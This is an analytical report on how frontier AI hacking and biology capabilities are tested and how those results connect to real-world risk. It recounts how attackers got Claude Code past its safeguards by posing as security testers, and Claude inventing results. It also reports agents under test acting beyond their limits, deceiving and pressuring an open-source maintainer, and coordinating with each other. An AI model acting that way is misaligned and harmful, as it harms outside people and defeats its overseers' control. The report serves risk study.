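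For the same reason, a zero on a range doesn't show that a model is far from solving it. AISI can partly address this on The Last Ones by counting completed steps. Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 16 steps on average, which put it halfway through. Partial progress is harder to measure on Zero Energy, because a network without a planned route has no fixed list of steps to count. Leaving out the planned route made the range more realistic but probably less useful for early warning.

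The time it takes to build a range adds to the problem. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon would slightly more than double during a five-month build. To keep the range hard for a year after that, its designers would have to plan 17 months ahead, for models with a time horizon about 12 times longer than today's. With AISI's older estimate of 8 months, the factor is about 4. This is only a rough calculation, because AISI doesn't use its ranges to measure time horizons. Every current model would also score zero on a range designed that far ahead, so it couldn't be used to compare them.

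## What AI systems have done on real computer systems

Nearly all the results so far come from exercises and networks prepared for testing. Evidence about systems that people use comes from authorized searches for flaws, detected attacks, and accidents in which agents under test acted on the real internet. Unlike test scores, most of this evidence doesn't come from a known number of attempts, so it is better for showing that something can happen than for estimating how often it would.

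### Authorized work on real systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week project that used frontier models to search AISI's cloud research platform for misconfigurations, which are mistakes in how a system is set up. The search ran on a staging copy of the platform, with the same defenses as the live version but no real users or data. AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data or credentials.

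A model working as an autonomous agent found an attack that chained five independent steps, required nothing from the victim and cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the attack path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A security researcher who worked with a model and approved each of its actions also found the mistake underlying the attack.

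AISI compares the skills involved to those its cyber ranges test, and the study covers cloud systems, which Zero Energy left out. But the study gives much less information than a range result does about how often a model would succeed. It was limited to one organization's platform, and AISI doesn't report how many attempts the agents made or how many of the models found the five-step path.

The study's most unusual evidence is about whether security systems detected the autonomous agents. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of their activity as a security event, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't say whether those alerts came early enough for someone to stop the attack, or whether it had told the agents to stay hidden. So the result suggests that good monitoring can detect an agent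 like this, but not that it would have kept the data safe.

The easiest method to set up, having a coding agent only read the platform's source code, needed the most human work. It produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit, and that some described deliberate design choices. The number of flaws an agent reports is therefore a poor measure of how well it performed.

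The same caution applies to a larger British exercise, described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Teams from nine government organizations used frontier models to scan their public code for a month. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical, but others were problems the organizations already knew about and had contained. The Centre found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them. It also concluded that how teams organized the work mattered more than which model they used, and that many near-frontier and frontier models scanned code about equally well.

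#### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closest to a test score on real systems. It gives a model a concrete objective against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no prescribed method of attack. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular tested two OpenAI models on the same 226 challenges, so these results can be compared with the models' results on Irregular's artificial exercises.

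| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercises in vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench (long simulated operations) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% | 38% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the short exploitation exercises but failed most of the challenges on real products, so the score would have been far too high as an estimate of its success against real software. The short exercises also understated its improvement over the older model. The score rose only from 85% to 100%, while the number of real-product challenges solved rose from 34 to 86, about two and a half times as many.

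Irregular chose the targets and included some that it expected to be very hard, so the 38% isn't an estimate of how much of the world's software the model could break. Irregular's expectations were only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Only the elite results matched its expectations. Irregular doesn't say how many elite challenges there were, so the zero score on them is difficult to interpret.

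Some individual successes are more persuasive than the percentages. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. The flaw was present in the latest release, so this ability carries over to software organizations use today, though an attacker would still need network access to a vulnerable server. The model also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

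#### Whether Mythos Preview was as big an advance in practice

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview's test results with reports from organizations that had used the model on their own software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that the best models hadn't saturated, so it looked for practical evidence of that skill.

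Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April through Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organizations was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times the baseline in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

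But the organizations were also searching much harder. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If each dollar had found as many flaws as before, a 3.6-fold rise in search spending would have produced the same increase in the count without any improvement in the models. Separating the effect of better models from that of more searching would require a comparison in which an older model searched the same code on the same budget, and nobody has published one.

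Epoch AI also considers curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but the curl result doesn't establish it, because even a much better model would find little in code with few flaws left.

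Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was real but the gain in finding them was unclear. It suspects that much of the practical benefit comes from fewer false alarms and better judgments about which flaws matter. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Cisco executive likewise says Mythos helps experienced staff reduce false positives, and another early user says it finds more with a weaker prompt than earlier models did. A standard test that already used good prompts would miss that second improvement. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) adds that the results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their work.

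### Recorded attacks

The best-documented misuse is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting data.

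People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The operators persuaded Claude to take part by posing as security professionals doing defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

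Tests of models working alone gave little sign that this was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that same month, had an estimated 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes on AISI's narrow tasks, and no model finished The Last Ones until the following April. But the operators supplied the plan and their software tracked progress, so they didn't need a model that could finish a long attack unaided. A score for autonomous attacks can understate what a well-organized group like this one could do with the same model.

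Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as credentials that didn't work. The attackers had to check every claim, which took time, whereas an automatic grader in a test rejects a false flag. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The success rate implied by "a handful" of about 30 targets isn't comparable to a result on a cyber range, because the operators may have put much more effort into some targets than others, and Anthropic began banning their accounts during its ten-day investigation. The company doesn't name the victims or publish the logs, so outsiders can't check its estimate of the AI's share of the work.

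#### Why recorded cases are a biased sample

Only attacks that someone detects and discloses enter the public record:

recorded cases = attacks × share detected × share of those disclosed

Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in a year, investigators detect 5% of them, and companies disclose a fifth of those. The public learns of 10. If detection improves to 10% the next year, the public learns of 20, the same number as if attacks had doubled and detection had not improved. A rise in disclosed attacks could therefore reflect more attacks or better detection, and the count alone can't show which.

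Detected cases of AI misuse aren't typical of all cases. Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no records with a developer. A victim may notice the intrusion without being able to tell that AI was involved. Attackers who split their work into innocent-looking requests are probably harder to catch, so the record may overrepresent careless attackers.

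AI companies also choose which cases of misuse to disclose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop (2026) reports that the cases include Russian-aligned espionage against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases to share and that these "aren't typical misuse," as the Florida radio station WDBO reports. The cases are therefore examples of what some attackers have tried, and can't be used to infer what most attackers do.

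Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over the year to March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had picked out, so the pattern may partly reflect which kinds of behavior the safeguards recognize and may not hold for attackers in general.

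Government warnings from 2026 mostly concern what attackers could do, so they don't supply the missing evidence about actual attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised in June that frontier AI can help both defenders and attackers find vulnerabilities, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. In December, the NCSC urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result, as Zorz reports. The advice may be sound, but it doesn't independently confirm the test result, because that result prompted it.

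Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms, and that the second edition, from 2026, describes real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state groups. These incidents show that such attacks happen, but not how common they are.

### When agents under test acted on the real internet

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one when some of its agents began acting against real people and organizations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

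AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

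Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. The usual error bar for 43 runs would therefore be misleading, since the nine cases contain less information than nine independent ones would.

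The incident is useful evidence of ability because hacking tests mostly leave out tasks with human targets. It shows that a model can devise a plan to deceive people and pursue it over many steps without anyone suggesting it. It is weaker evidence of whether such plans work, since the most serious attempts failed. AISI warns that some of these attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

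Commentators disagree about how much the incident reveals about the model's intentions. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relays the objection that nobody should be surprised when a model hacks real systems to reach a goal that could well involve hacking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This weakens the explanation that the model simply mistook the real world for a test. The dispute matters less for measuring skill, because a successful attack demonstrates skill whatever the model believes about its target.

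Similar accidents at other organizations did lead to break-ins. Paubox (2026) reports that OpenAI's models reached the internet while running a hacking benchmark in an environment meant to be isolated, and identified Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of information about the benchmark. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, compares AISI's incident with this one and with Claude's breaches of three companies during tests, which Anthropic disclosed.

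In another case, OpenAI reports, Irregular had given a fictional target a name that happened to match a real website's address. A mistake in the setup connected the test to the internet, and the model broke into the real site, apparently through a basic flaw. Nobody had prepared that site as a target, so the breach is good evidence that success in exercises carries over to poorly protected systems, though it provides no evidence about well-protected ones. Records of these accidents are also biased in the same way as records of attacks, because a failed attempt on a real site is much easier to overlook than a breach.

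### How the incidents changed the tests

The AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker would have. After the incident, it paused the riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened control over internet access, added real-time monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs them.

The new tests are safer but less like an attacker's situation. The controls also stop agents from deceiving people outside the test, a method the agents had chosen themselves and that a criminal would have no reason to give up. Other changes, such as extra checks that a task can be solved by the intended route, should make scores more meaningful.

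Scores from before and after the summer of 2026 are harder to compare. If a model tested in November scores lower than one tested in May, the cause may be the lack of internet access rather than weaker skills. If it scores higher, as the Astra models did on a harder range, it may have improved more than the scores suggest. AISI could estimate the effect by running one model on the same tasks twice, once with live internet access and once with a stored copy of common tools and documents, if it could make the live version safe enough.

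AISI has also moved its study of this behavior into simulations. In September, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations are a safer way to compare models, but it is again uncertain how much a simulated attack shows about a real one.

### Where real-world evidence and test results agree

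Real-world evidence confirms that models can do the main things the hacking tests measure. They have found previously unknown flaws in current software, written working exploits and chained several steps together in a real cloud platform. They have also broken into live systems, both for attackers and by accident. The evidence is strongest for poorly protected targets and for attacks in which people direct the model.

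In practice, models have succeeded less reliably and saved less work than one would expect from their test scores. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on short exercises but failed most FrontierCyber challenges, and Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear than its advantage in exploiting them. People still have to check the flaws that models report and fix them. Aspen Digital argues that the new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Slow repair limits the benefit to defenders more than it limits the danger from attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw.

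The evidence can't yet show how often an autonomous agent would succeed against a company whose security staff are watching, or how many attackers use these models. The lack of a publicly known attack on the scale of the Zero Energy runs is only weak reassurance, because the strongest models are a few months old, their public versions have safeguards that AISI switched off, and successful intrusions can stay hidden for a long time. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* cites research by RAND, a US think tank, which found that exploits for unknown flaws had historically stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery.

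## From hacking ability to an estimate of harm

Tests and incidents show what models can do to computer systems, but not how much damage to expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses an international safety standard's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm to people with its severity. A hacking score helps estimate only part of the probability.

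### Risk as a product

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the harm from a type of attack by multiplying four terms:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Better defenses lower the chance of success. Attackers could already do some harm without the model, so the harm it adds is the product calculated with the model minus the product calculated without it.

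The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker has to write an exploit and then complete the rest of the attack before anyone stops it. No earlier model could write the exploit, but a new model writes it 60% of the time, whether or not the attacker could have written it alone. Access to the new model raises novices' success rate at writing the exploit from 2% to 61% (1 − 0.98 × 0.4) and professionals' from 90% to 96%.

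| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 500 | 5 |
| Attempts each per year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of writing the exploit | 2% → 61% | 90% → 96% |
| Chance of completing the rest | 10% | 30% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $2 million → $61 million | $270 million → $288 million |

The same rise in capability multiplies the harm from novices by 30 and adds 7% to the harm from professionals. Changes in the other terms could matter just as much. If professionals used the model to launch ten times as many attacks, the harm from professionals would reach $2.9 billion, which no test of exploit writing would predict. If defenders cut novices' chance of completing an attack from 10% to 1%, the harm from novices would fall to $6 million.

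### The case against relying on capability scores

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that many evaluators present a solved task as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and analyzes the consequences. A capability test identifies the hazard but supplies only part of the frequency estimate.

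Their main example is phishing. Language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint center saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sudden drop in attacks that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Attackers were probably not limited by their ability to write emails, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures. They cite an argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, to find the most gullible recipients. If so, a test of how fluently a model writes does not measure how useful it is to scammers.

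One proposal is to estimate the frequency of attacks from the model's reliability and from factors that affect whether attackers adopt it: lower costs, the ability to attack more targets at once, less need for expertise, and a better chance of evading defenses. Severity depends on who adopts the model, whether it enables new kinds of attack, and whether it brings in new attackers.

In their case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda put 100 technical questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, worded neutrally, as a careful attacker might. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because a chat assistant speeds up known techniques without greatly increasing the number of targets or letting a complete novice carry out a whole attack. But the framework has no weights or cut-offs, so another analyst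 could apply the same factors and call the risk high.

Results from 2026 have made that rating out of date. Agents have since taken over simulated company networks on their own, and attackers have used a commercial coding agent against real organizations. In 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda described the skill needed to build a scaffold as a barrier to adoption, but they warned that the risk would rise considerably if anyone could download tools that automate the later stages of an attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro now fits that description fairly well.

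Their central argument still holds, because none of the newer tests measures how many people will attack or how much damage they will do. They also considered the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. Their own case study went out of date quickly, which gives that objection some force.

### What an attack costs and earns

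Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked evaluators to report economic measures, because a criminal who wants money will attack only when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes an early estimate of $12,500 for one attempt at The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range. That figure was the full token budget multiplied by the price of Mythos Preview's output. AISI later put the cost of runs of that size at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

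With a 10% chance of success, an attacker who pays $12,500 per attempt needs a payoff of $125,000 to break even, while one who pays $85 needs only $850. The two figures are for different models and omit other deterrents, such as the risk of arrest. But the gap is wide enough to determine whether small businesses are worth attacking.

Some hacking targets have a known dollar value. Researchers in a program run by Anthropic tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. On contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, three models developed exploits worth $4.6 million in total. The researchers then had two models search simulated versions of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws and produced exploits worth $3,694. The usage fees for GPT-5 were $3,476.

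The profit from the new flaws was therefore only about $220. The $4.6 million came from contracts already known to be vulnerable, so it is better evidence of skill than of what an attacker would earn by searching for flaws. Stolen hospital records are also much harder to price than cryptocurrency.

### Asking experts to connect scores with attacks

No public dataset links benchmark scores to successful attacks, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the link. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour pilot on one attack step, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware inside a large company. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve.

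Forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The wide range came largely from disagreement between two discussion groups. For a model that could solve a task that took the fastest human team about four hours, final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought such a model would make up for many criminals' lack of skill, while the second thought real malware work was much messier than isolated puzzles and few people knew how to use a model well.

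The researchers point out that more scores on similar exercises wouldn't settle that disagreement. The sample was also very small, with only seven experts completing every estimate. The researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

The larger study by Murray and colleagues, from December 2025, covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It divides each attack into tactics, such as gaining access and moving between machines, and assumes the attacker must succeed at all of them. Nine human experts each made about 50 estimates to link benchmark tasks to the terms of one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

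With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the calculation, because the experts' ranges were narrower than those in the baseline data, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

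In the scenario that both human experts and the language model assessed, their probability estimates differed by about 6% on average. But the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the experts', and the experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the model's.

Those quantities are the least reliable part of the estimate, because their errors multiply. If each of the four terms is typically off by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of four (2^√4). If an expert overestimates all four by a factor of two, the product is 16 times too high. The study also has no benchmark for deceiving people, assumes attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and leaves out how defenders would respond. Its estimates can't rise beyond the level set by the hardest benchmark task, so two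 models that solve every task get the same risk estimate, however much their abilities differ. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### RAND's tests with novices and agents

A more direct approach is to measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 people that AISI commissioned RAND to run. The participants attempted three attack chains, which are sequences of tasks that make up a whole attack. Half of the participants could use frontier models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

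Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical skills. These differences were generally not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. For example, with 40 novices in each group and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so a true gain of 18 points would often not be significant.

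AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers think the AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. The models refused requests from half of the people with AI access, so the trial reflects models with safeguards on, unlike AISI's tests of maximum ability.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stopped responding.

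RAND concludes that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. The inference is reasonable, but no novices took part in the second study. Its models were also newer and worked as agents instead of chatbots, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered more. In one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, which would make an attack look easier than it was.

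Evidence from hacking competitions is mixed on how much AI helps less skilled hackers. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams ended up handing whole tasks to AI, and that novices' poor prompts led to failures. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI gave lower-ranked teams the largest advantage in another contest. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so those that did may have been more skilled to begin with. RAND's second study suggests that prompting skill matters less now that agents plan more of the work themselves.

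Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They argue that capture-the-flag exercises are nearly too easy for current models, and that tests of attackers alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders. Experts disagree about which side benefits more. In a survey covered by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% said AI was helping attackers more in the near term, although more than 80% expected it to improve every kind of defense they were asked about. A test with defenders could replace some of this opinion with measurement, but it would cost more, and the result would depend on the defenders' skill.

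### Arguing that a model is too weak to cause harm

A developer may not need a full estimate of harm if it can show that a model lacks the skill to cause that harm. This is an inability argument, one form of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking. The template came from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. Each step of the argument depends on a result carrying over to something the developer hasn't tested.

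| Step | Example from the template | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the easiest threats | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level in attacking critical infrastructure | Failure at easy attacks implies failure at harder ones |
| Choose proxy tasks | Capture-the-flag exercises stand in for finding and exploiting flaws | Failure on exercises implies failure on real systems |
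| Set a threshold | The model's help leaves the non-expert below an apprentice's score | Scores in a study reflect what real attackers can do |
| Test the model | The results stay below the threshold | Attackers can't get more out of the model than the testers did |

The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If each of the four steps had an independent 90% chance of holding, the whole argument would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might pick tasks that its model does badly, for example, or a state might train the model further on a secret collection of software flaws.

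Kimi K3's results show how the argument can go wrong. A developer that used only ExploitBench as its proxy would have wrongly concluded that the model could not complete the 32-step network attack.

The best models now pass the kind of proxy tasks the template uses, including most of AISI's expert-level exercises. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. Passing these tasks doesn't show that a model will cause harm, but inability to do them is no longer a reason to think it won't.

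Developers can still use the argument for weaker models, or make narrower claims about the strongest ones. For instance, GPT-6 Astra failed all of Irregular's elite challenges, which supports a claim that it can't reliably break into the best-protected products, at least with the scaffold and budget Irregular used. For most purposes, though, developers of frontier models now have to argue that their safeguards prevent harm. That argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

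### From a test result to a decision

Developers also use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger precautions chosen in advance. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches "Critical," the company's top level for hacking, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

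On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It took precautions on that basis, before it had established that the model was capable of such attacks. It restricted Astra's network access, added protection against theft of the model, paused internal work that didn't meet the new security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. By early September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

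AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition best, since the models received only a goal and worked out their own way through the network. They fully meet that part only if a simulated network with no defenders, where the attacker accidentally got a head start, counts as a hardened target. One network can't show that a model can break into "many" critical systems, as the first part requires. Irregular's tests on real products are more relevant to that part, but their results were mixed. Together, these results are good evidence for taking precautions, but the models may not meet the full definition.

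A capability threshold also leaves out most of the factors in the risk formula. Murray and colleagues object that developers who don't measure risk can't know how much their precautions reduce it, or whether those precautions are sufficient. GPT-6 Astra's rating would be the same whether ten criminals or ten thousand had unrestricted access to it. A limit on expected harm would account for the number of attackers, but existing estimates of harm can differ more than tenfold. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because a number would have suggested more precision than the evidence allowed. Developers can at least test capability before release, when nobody yet knows how many attackers will use the model.

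## Biology and chemistry: from written answers to laboratory work

Most tests in biology and chemistry end with a written answer, whereas a model that takes over a simulated network has carried out the attack itself, and much the same commands might work on a real network. Before a written answer can cause harm, a person has to obtain materials, do the work by hand, and notice and correct mistakes, sometimes after waiting days for a result. The person may also ask the model the wrong question or believe a wrong answer. So predicting risk from a high score in these fields also requires evidence of what people manage to do with the model's help.

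### AISI's written tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) starts by testing knowledge and moves towards practice. Its two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that AISI uses open-ended questions because they give a much fuller picture of a model's abilities than multiple-choice ones, though they are harder to grade. Experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, according to AISI's December 2025 Trends Report. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024 and the chemistry experts a few months later.

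In the next test, a model writes a laboratory protocol and other language models grade it. The graders first rated protocols as feasible in late 2024. AISI then had selected protocols checked in a laboratory, which confirmed that they were feasible. This is better evidence than a grade from another model, but AISI checked only some of the protocols, and instructions that work for an expert may still fail for a novice.

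In AISI's uplift study on virus-recovery protocols, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates can't be worked out from the odds ratio alone. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply a 34% success rate with AI, and if 50% had, it would imply 82%.

Troubleshooting questions come closest to testing the help a person would want during an experiment. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms. Some questions include photographs, such as one of a culture dish. Models did far worse than a PhD student on these until mid-2025, when one model beat the experts on two of three sets.

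Models did less well when they had to combine steps. In a computer-based DNA design task, they could reliably fetch sequences from an online database when AISI told them which ones, but they struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

AISI says its troubleshooting results translate into real help. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI's statement doesn't compare them with novices who had no model. The novices who used the model more may also have been more determined, and might have done better anyway.

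### What "better than experts" means

AISI's charts show models' scores relative to the experts' score, so the same lead can stand for very different actual scores.

| Test | Expert score | Score of a model 60% better | Largest possible lead over experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 61% | 163% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 70% | 127% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | 77% | 108% |
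| Easiest set of image questions for experts | 64% | Impossible | 56% |

A model has more room to beat experts when their score is lower. A model that answered every question correctly would lead experts by almost three times as much on the biology questions as on the last set of image questions. Leads over experts therefore can't show which field models are strongest in.

A model can also score far higher than experts and still make many errors. If experts score 44%, a model that does 90% better scores about 84%. If we treat that score as its chance of getting any one question right, it has only a 42% chance of getting all five of five independent questions right (0.84⁵). A trained biologist may spot a wrong answer that a novice might spend a week acting on.

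It also matters who the experts were and why they did badly. AISI deliberately made the questions hard, and it counted some professionals without a PhD as equivalent to those with one, such as people with several years in biosecurity policy. Experts may also have faced questions outside their own specialty, but that can't explain every such result. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a February post published by METR (2026). Even so, someone who answers fewer than half of a set of hard questions may run experiments successfully every week, because a written test leaves out practical skill, second attempts and advice from colleagues.

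The questions are also tidier than laboratory work. For the troubleshooting questions in *LABBench2* (2026), a public test, experts plant a protocol error that would clearly ruin the result, and the model has to find it. A real experiment may have several errors or none, and its result may be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) similarly criticizes tests built on images chosen for scientific papers, and introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. Interpreting messy data is still a written task, though. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which scores models' plans for DNA experiments in a simulator, acknowledges that it doesn't directly measure whether models improve results at the bench.

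### Novices in the laboratory

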